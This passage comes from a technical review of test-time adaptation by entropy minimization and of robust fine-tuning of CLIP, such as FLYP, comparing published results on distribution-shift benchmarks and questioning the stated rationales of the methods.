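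Other losses give other pseudo-labels. PolyLoss, a newer alternative to cross-entropy, adds a penalty of ε times one minus the probability of the correct class. Its conjugate pseudo-label ỹ solves

[I + ε(diag(p) − ppᵀ)] ỹ = p.

For p = (0.8, 0.2) and ε = 1, the matrix in brackets has rows (1.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 1.16), and the solution is about (0.73, 0.27). If 73% of identical-looking images belonged to the first class, a model trained on them with PolyLoss would give that class a probability of 0.8, because the extra penalty favours the more likely class. The pseudo-label corrects for this by converting the 0.8 back to about 0.73.

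The argument so far applies to a model's own training data. To extend it to shifted data, Goyal and colleagues assume that the source model is already near-optimal on that data. This assumption is strong, and it is least plausible for the models that most need adapting. If a model gives 99% probability to the wrong class in a two-class problem, its entropy is only 0.06 while its true cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and minimizing the entropy will make the mistake worse.

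### How much conjugate labels help

The table shows error rates in percent on CIFAR-100-C. Hard pseudo-labels put all the probability on the top class, and softmax pseudo-labels use the model's predicted probabilities. Robust pseudo-labels use a loss that tolerates some wrong labels, and MEMO minimizes the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of an image.

| Training loss | Temperature | Hard | Robust | MEMO | Softmax | Entropy | Conjugate |
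|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 45.22 | 39.80 | 38.52 | 41.15 | 41.15 | 41.15 |
| Cross-entropy | tuned | 45.22 | 36.37 | 37.38 | 36.10 | 36.10 | 36.10 |
| PolyLoss | 1 | 40.47 | 42.86 | 39.90 | 41.00 | 40.12 | 38.17 |
| PolyLoss | tuned | 40.47 | 39.80 | 39.23 | 37.04 | 38.23 | 36.83 |

With cross-entropy, the last three methods are the same. Tuning the temperature cuts their error from 41.15% to 36.10%, so robust pseudo-labels and MEMO no longer outperform them. Much of the apparent progress since TENT had come from comparing new methods with a badly tuned version of it.

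With PolyLoss, conjugate labels have the lowest error, at 36.83% compared with 38.23% for entropy. But softmax pseudo-labels are only 0.2 points behind, and the plain cross-entropy model with tuned entropy has a lower error than all of them. The advantage of conjugate labels is also small for models trained on squared loss. On CIFAR-100-C, tuned entropy gives these models a slightly lower error than the conjugate loss (43.21% compared with 43.39%), although in theory the conjugate loss should do better.

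Goyal and colleagues tuned the temperature and learning rate on the four labelled validation corruptions, and they acknowledge that someone with no labels would have to guess these values. Their best evidence for conjugate pseudo-labels may therefore be a test without temperature tuning, in which they adapted a PolyLoss model trained on house numbers to handwritten digits. Its error was 28.33% before adaptation, 14.28% with entropy minimization and 10.73% with conjugate pseudo-labels.

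Wang and Wibisono (2022) proved in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* that conjugate pseudo-labels have an advantage over hard ones in a simple case. Their data form two Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The best w points in the direction of μ.

Under squared loss, hard labels pull w·x towards 1 or −1. Without noise, w stops growing along μ once w·x reaches these targets, and any component of w orthogonal to μ remains, so w never aligns exactly with μ. The conjugate loss, −½(w·x)², has no such stopping point. Each step of size η multiplies the ratio of w's component along μ to its orthogonal component by 1 + η‖μ‖²/(1 + ησ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The direction of w therefore converges exponentially fast to that of μ if the classifier starts out better than chance.

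The failure of hard labels is a limited problem, because without noise any classifier that starts better than chance already makes no mistakes. In their simulations, though, conjugate labels also reached a lower error than hard labels. For logistic and exponential losses, they proved that both kinds of label converge without noise, but only at a logarithmic rate. The analysis covers two classes and assumes unlimited data at each step.

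### Collapse

A model can reach zero entropy by confidently assigning every image to the same class. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that this collapse starts with a bias present before adaptation. They trained a model on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others, where about half the images showed tumours. At one hospital, the model initially called 62.8% of images normal, and adaptation improved this to 52.4%. At another, the share rose from 85% to 100%, so the model no longer detected any tumours. On foggy ImageNet images, the share classified as geysers rose from 25.5% to 99.3%, although the true share was 0.2%.

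They attribute this to the geometry of the features. The shift moves many images of one class across the decision boundary, where they mix with images of another. Entropy minimization then tightens the mixed cluster as if it were a single class and draws in more of the uncertain images. Their remedy gives each predicted class equal weight in the loss. This suits balanced test sets, but in ordinary screening most tissue may be normal, in which case skewed predictions would be correct. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also warns that adaptation can amplify bias when class proportions have changed severely.

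Adaptation can also work at first and fail later. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tracked the internal representations of test images over many steps. At first the images formed tighter clusters near the training images of the same class, and accuracy rose. Later the clusters drifted away from the training images, and accuracy fell. The paper also casts doubt on the original rationale for TENT, that the model learns from its confident, correct predictions. Adapting only on images that the model had initially misclassified still raised accuracy on held-out images by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points with all the images.

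In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on streams of up to 7.5 million images with slowly changing corruptions. Averaged over five benchmarks, a ResNet-50 scored 20.5% without adaptation, 9.2% with TENT and 1.9% with conjugate pseudo-labels. For this network the conjugate loss is entropy with a temperature, so the gap between TENT and conjugate pseudo-labels probably reflects their settings, including a learning rate four times as high for conjugate pseudo-labels. Recomputing the normalization statistics without gradient steps gave 28.9%. The best method, at 37.9%, minimized a weighted entropy and reset the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) instead resets the model when its average entropy becomes too low.

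Researchers have recently applied entropy minimization to language models, where the predictions are probabilities for the next token. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, note that it can improve reasoning without labelled answers but allows the same shortcuts as in image classification. For example, a model can lower its entropy by inflating the logits. Doubling them turns probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) into (0.94, 0.06), which cuts the entropy by more than half without changing the answer. ZeroSiam passes the model's features through a small extra layer, minimizes the entropy of the resulting prediction, and penalizes any difference between that prediction and the one made without the layer. Chen and colleagues report more stable results than earlier methods on image classification and language-model reasoning. The penalty guards against collapse but doesn't measure whether a confident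 answer is correct.

### Tuning without labels

Collapse depends on settings such as the learning rate, and users without labels can't tell which setting works best. Choosing the one with the lowest entropy can fail badly. When Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) did this for TENT on CIFAR-100-C in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 53.6% for the unadapted model and 60.2% for the best setting. Using a hundred labelled test images to choose the setting gave 59.2%. On DomainNet-126, a collection of images in several styles, even the best setting left TENT 2.5 points below the unadapted model. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) also found that label-free selection rules did not choose the unadapted model when adaptation did harm.

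Kolter's group found a possible solution by combining TTA with agreement-on-the-line. In work published in its final form in 2024, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared models before and after adaptation on nine shifts, using seven TTA methods. On Camelyon17, where ID accuracy had said little about OOD accuracy, TENT raised the R² of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the average error of ALine's accuracy estimates fell from 11.99% to 2.34%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 10.76%.)

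The gains were uneven. On ImageNet-C, ALine-D's error fell only from 5.95% to 4.57% with TENT, and on the wildlife-camera images it rose slightly, from 2.82% to 2.96%.

Kim and colleagues explain the restored lines with a theorem from Miller and colleagues' work on accuracy-on-the-line. Suppose that two classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ, and that the shift only rescales them, to means ±αμ and covariance γ²Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

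ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)) and OOD accuracy = Φ((α/γ) · θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)).

On the probit scale, the OOD accuracy of every linear classifier is α/γ times its ID accuracy, so all the classifiers lie on one line. If α/γ = 0.75, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has about 83% OOD accuracy. This relationship fails when the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance. Gaussian noise changes the covariance's shape because it adds equal variance in every direction. It most harms classifiers that rely on directions in which the original images vary little, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies.

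Adaptation largely removes such changes from the features that enter a network's final, linear layer. Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between ID and OOD features on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. A similarity of 1 means that only the scale differs. With TENT, the similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The theorem then predicts a slope of 0.753, close to the measured 0.778. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone worked almost as well, so entropy minimization contributes little to restoring the line.

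The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. The theorem covers accuracy but not agreement. It also compares classifiers that share the same features, whereas each network has its own, so the networks fall on a common line only if α/γ is similar across them.

The lines hold whether or not adaptation improves accuracy. On ImageNet-C images with shot noise, adapted models were still about 40 points less accurate than on ID data but lay close to a line. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, adaptation either didn't improve accuracy or reduced it, and the lines remained. If the unadapted models also follow a line, a user can therefore estimate accuracy before and after adaptation and keep the original model when its estimated accuracy is higher.

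Models adapted by the same method with different settings also tend to fall on one line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. If the line slopes upward, the setting with the best ID accuracy should also have the best OOD accuracy, so labelled ID data is enough to choose it. Different TTA methods have different lines, so choosing between methods also requires ALine's estimates of OOD accuracy.

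For TENT, the ID-accuracy rule chose models whose accuracy was on average 0.36 points below the best available on CIFAR-10-C and 0.62 points below on Camelyon17. One rival rule was off by 23.5 points on Camelyon17 but did better on ImageNet-C, where its gap was 1.05 points, compared with 4.0 for the ID-accuracy rule. When only the learning rate varied, the ID-accuracy rule was off by 9.7 points on ImageNet-C, because models with very low learning rates deviated from the line.

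Cygert and colleagues independently tested a similar rule, which measures accuracy on the original data after adaptation. It was the only label-free rule that clearly separated usable models from collapsed ones, though it often missed the best setting. Its chosen setting gave accuracy within 0.3 points of the best for TENT on CIFAR-100-C, but 7.1 points below the best on ImageNet-C for EATA, a method that skips uncertain images.

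The approach works best for networks with batch normalization. For networks without it, adapting only the final layer gave an R² of just 0.46 for agreement. The lines were also less consistent for networks with layer normalization, which is common in transformers. The approach also needs ID data, which many TTA methods are designed to do without. However, Kim and colleagues found that 5% of the original ID data gave nearly the same estimates as the full set.

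## Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss: the FLYP method

A model's robustness to distribution shift also depends on how it was trained before use. For example, fine-tuning a pretrained model on labelled images can make it less accurate on shifted data.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors (embeddings) of the same dimension. OpenAI trained the encoders on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, so that each image's embedding ended up close to that of its caption. CLIP can therefore classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

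A mid-sized version of CLIP classifies 68.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, and averages 58.7% on five shifted versions of ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adds a linear head to the image encoder and trains both with cross-entropy, raises ID accuracy to 81.4% but lowers average OOD accuracy to 54.8%. Accuracy rises from 61.9% to 71.2% on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but falls from 77.7% to 66.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions.

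Fine-tuning strengthens the features that separate the classes in the training images, but the loss does not protect features that matter only for other kinds of image. Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can distort the pretrained features. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured the change with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an embedding into a few recognizable features. They found that only 19% of the original features survived ordinary fine-tuning. The true share is probably higher, because the autoencoder was trained on the original model and could no longer reconstruct the new embeddings, so some features may have moved rather than disappeared.

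By 2022 there were two leading remedies. LP-FT, from Kumar and colleagues, first trains the head alone with the encoder frozen ("linear probing") and then fine-tunes everything. A badly fitting head causes large changes to the encoder early in training, and fitting it first makes them smaller. Weight ensembling, from Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

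θ = α · θ_after + (1 − α) · θ_before.

The result is a single model that needs no extra compute at inference. Varying α between 0 and 1 gives different trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy.

### How FLYP works

Both remedies keep the cross-entropy loss. In work published in its final form in 2023, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, went back to the loss that CLIP was pretrained on. Their method, FLYP, works as follows:

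1. Take a batch of labelled images and turn each label into a caption, using a template such as "a photo of a {class}" picked at random from a list.
2. Compute the embeddings of the images and captions, scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the contrastive loss, which rewards each image for being close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch.
4. Update both encoders to reduce the loss.

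The fine-tuned model then classifies images exactly as zero-shot CLIP does. There is no new head.

If u_i is the embedding of image i and v_i is the embedding of its caption, the loss is

L = −Σ_i log [exp(u_i·v_i) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j)] − Σ_i log [exp(u_i·v_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j·v_i)].

The first sum treats the captions in the batch as classes and scores how well the model picks the right caption for each image. The second scores how well it picks the right image for each caption. (CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a learned scale, left out here.)

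The table compares FLYP with the alternatives on ImageNet and iWildCam. iWildCam contains wildlife-camera photographs of 182 species, and its OOD photographs come from different cameras than its ID ones. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. For the ensembled models, α is the value with the best ID validation accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD |
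|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ensembled | 82.5 | 61.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| LP-FT, ensembled | 82.1 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| FLYP, ensembled | 82.9 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 37.1 |

FLYP has the best ID scores throughout, but its advantage on shifted data is less clear. On ImageNet, its OOD accuracy is about the same as LP-FT's before ensembling, which adds 3.0 points to FLYP and 1.3 to LP-FT. On iWildCam, the 95% confidence interval for FLYP's OOD score (35.6 ± 1.2) overlaps with the intervals for ordinary fine-tuning (35.0 ± 0.5) and LP-FT (34.7 ± 0.4). The intervals for FLYP and LP-FT still overlap slightly after ensembling.

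Goyal and colleagues report an average OOD gain of 4.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning across seven datasets. Five of the seven are ImageNet shifts, and they account for about nine-tenths of the total gain.

FLYP also does well with very few labels. With 32 training examples per class, it scored 68.0% on classifying images of sentences as positive or negative, compared with 63.6% for LP-FT and 60.5% for zero-shot CLIP.

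### The puzzle of identical captions

A batch often contains several images of the same class, and their captions may be identical. The contrastive loss still rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption and not to the other copies, which is impossible. Suppose a batch has two cats and two dogs, and both images in each class have the same caption. For each cat image, the two cat captions get equal probability, so neither can get more than 1/2. The same is true for the dogs. Even with perfect embeddings, the first sum in the loss can't fall below −log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69, per image.

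These class collisions should be worst when there are few classes. Goyal and colleagues masked the colliding terms on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and accuracy fell by 1.3%. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, even where the pretraining loss seems wasteful.

The algebra suggests a more ordinary explanation. On PatchCamelyon every class had a single caption. Let s_c be an image's similarity to the caption for class c, and n_c the number of images of that class in the batch. For an image of class y, the first sum contributes

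−log [exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c)].

If every class appears n times, this equals

ln n − log [exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c)],

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a constant. The constant is the ln 2 in the example with cats and dogs. It has no gradient, so it doesn't affect training at all.

Masking does affect training. If it removes the other copies of the correct caption from the denominator, then in a batch of 256 split evenly between two classes, the correct caption counts once and the wrong one 128 times. The loss then treats an image that the model classifies correctly with 99% probability as if that probability were 44%. Training therefore keeps adjusting the model to fit images it has already learned, which could easily do harm.

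*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) handles collisions another way, dividing the target equally among all the captions in the batch that belong to the image's class. When those captions are identical, the loss is the same as FLYP's, apart from a constant factor. The PatchCamelyon result is therefore evidence against one particular correction, and only weak evidence that matching pretraining matters for its own sake.

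Collisions may matter more when captions differ within a class. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026), in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, had a language model write captions for each training image and added a loss term that pulls images towards other captions from their class. Their method averaged 82.08% accuracy over 12 datasets, compared with 81.49% for FLYP and 77.39% for cross-entropy fine-tuning. With a different image encoder, the advantage over FLYP shrank to 0.16 points. FLYP, with its simple templates, therefore already achieved most of the improvement over cross-entropy, at least on ID data, which is all they tested.

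### What the other ablations show

Besides the loss, FLYP differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways, and Goyal and colleagues tested them separately:

- **Cross-entropy with both encoders.** This version uses the caption embeddings as the head and updates both encoders. It did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet. On iWildCam it was 2 points worse ID and 0.6 points worse OOD.
- **Frozen text encoder.** Keeping the contrastive loss but updating only the image encoder also hurt on ImageNet, and cost 2.5 points ID and 1.3 points OOD on iWildCam.
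- **A single template.** Using one caption template for ImageNet instead of 80 made no difference before ensembling.
- **Both losses together.** Adding cross-entropy to the contrastive loss cost 2.6 points ID and 0.5 points OOD on iWildCam.

These results rule out the idea that FLYP works only because it updates the text encoder or varies the captions. They fit the hypothesis that the fine-tuning loss should match the pretraining loss, much as the best loss for test-time adaptation depends on the original training loss. But they don't explain why matching helps, which Goyal and colleagues call an open challenge.

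The first sum in FLYP's loss is very close to cross-entropy. One remaining difference is the second sum, which compares images for a given caption. Another is that a batch of 512 ImageNet images contains only about 400 of the 1,000 classes, so each image is compared with fewer wrong captions.

A third difference is the factor n_c, which matters when some classes are much more common than others. Training with cross-entropy biases a model towards common classes. With FLYP, the counts in the denominator already account for class frequency, so the similarities don't have to reflect it. The counts are not used at prediction time, so the model is less biased towards common classes. This could explain part of the gain on iWildCam, where the species are very unevenly represented but count equally in the score. None of the ablations separates these possibilities.

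*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on OOD error for robust fine-tuning in general. The bound relies on strong assumptions, including that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. It is a sum that includes the ID calibration error and d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their normalized covariance matrix. A small σ means that some features are nearly redundant, so the bound is lower when features are diverse. It is also lower when the model is well calibrated on ID data.

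The bound is too loose to predict an error rate. Because σ can't exceed 1, the bound is always at least d, while the errors can't exceed 1. The bound also applies to any loss, so it doesn't explain why the pretraining loss would be best. But it led to a useful method, CaRot, which adds to the contrastive loss a penalty that encourages diverse features and a term that keeps predictions close to those of a running average of the model. Oh and colleagues also found that FLYP is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on shifted data but worse calibrated.

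### Newer methods

Several later methods beat plain FLYP on ImageNet's distribution shifts. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *StarFT* that a model tuned with FLYP on ImageNet relied more on backgrounds than CLIP did, and was worse at recognizing land birds in front of water and water birds in front of land. Their method adds captions that mention irrelevant details, such as "in the mountains", and penalizes the model if its responses to them drift from the original CLIP's. Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT, which trains with cross-entropy and penalizes the model for activating features that were inactive in CLIP. They also tested a much simpler penalty, the squared distance between each image's new and original embeddings.

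The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over four of the five ImageNet shifts, excluding ObjectNet. The ensembled FLYP figures come from Goyal and colleagues. The rest come from the comparison by Morelli and colleagues, who took some of them from earlier papers.

| Method | Main loss | ImageNet ID | Four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Contrastive | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| FLYP, ensembled | Contrastive | 82.9 | 63.7 |
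| CaRot | Contrastive | 83.1 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ensembled | Cross-entropy | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | Contrastive | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Squared-distance penalty | Cross-entropy | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | Cross-entropy | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The results for the squared-distance penalty are the strongest evidence against FLYP's rationale. Fine-tuning with this penalty keeps the cross-entropy loss and leaves the text encoder unchanged, yet on ImageNet it does better on shifted data than FLYP with ensembling, with almost the same ID accuracy. Staying close to the pretrained embeddings therefore seems to matter more there than using the pretraining loss. On iWildCam, where CLIP's original features work poorly and the model has more to learn, the penalty's OOD score was 34.7, compared with 36.6 for FLYP.

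Ordinary fine-tuning with ensembling also does better here than in the original FLYP paper, where it averaged 61.9% on these four shifts. Its ID accuracy is lower here, so the difference probably comes from a value of α that gives more weight to the original CLIP. Rankings of ensembled methods depend on the choice of α.

Fine-tuning can also make CLIP worse at other tasks. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then tested it zero-shot on ten unrelated datasets. Its average accuracy fell from 66.0% to 49.5% with FLYP and to 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On flowers, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 39.7% with FLYP.

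Their own method, DiVE, adds a constraint to FLYP. It runs a separate set of captioned images through the model and penalizes differences in how far, and in which direction, their embeddings have moved since pretraining. If all the embeddings move by the same vector, their relative positions stay the same. DiVE kept 63.7% accuracy on the ten datasets. It averaged 63.2% on ImageNet's five shifts, compared with 59.5% in their run of FLYP, but Goyal and colleagues got the same 63.2% from FLYP with ensembling. DiVE's main benefit is therefore that it preserves CLIP's other abilities, which needs up to three million extra captioned images.

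### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Such attacks cut CLIP's average accuracy on 14 datasets from 62.0% to 2.4% in tests by Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, borrows its title from the earlier FLYP paper. The usual defence is to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet images with cross-entropy.

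Xing and colleagues first replaced cross-entropy with FLYP's loss on the same ImageNet labels, which didn't help. Accuracy under one standard attack was 32.9%, compared with 33.8% for cross-entropy. They then applied the contrastive loss to attacked versions of a million web images with their original captions. Averaged over three attacks, accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 33.0% for the standard defence. Adding two penalties on changes in the model's outputs and embeddings raised accuracy to 38.4%.

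Individual captions seem to account for most of the improvement. With both penalties, accuracy under the strongest attack was 33.9% for cross-entropy on ImageNet labels, 36.9% for the contrastive loss with a machine-written caption for each ImageNet image, and 37.7% for the web images. FLYP's captions contain no more information than the class labels, so FLYP copies the pretraining loss but not the data.

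Updating the text encoder, which helped in the original FLYP experiments, lowered accuracy here from 39.2% to 35.7% under attack and from 55.8% to 53.8% on unaltered images. Xing and colleagues suspect that updating it distorts the text encoder needlessly, since the attacks alter only the images.
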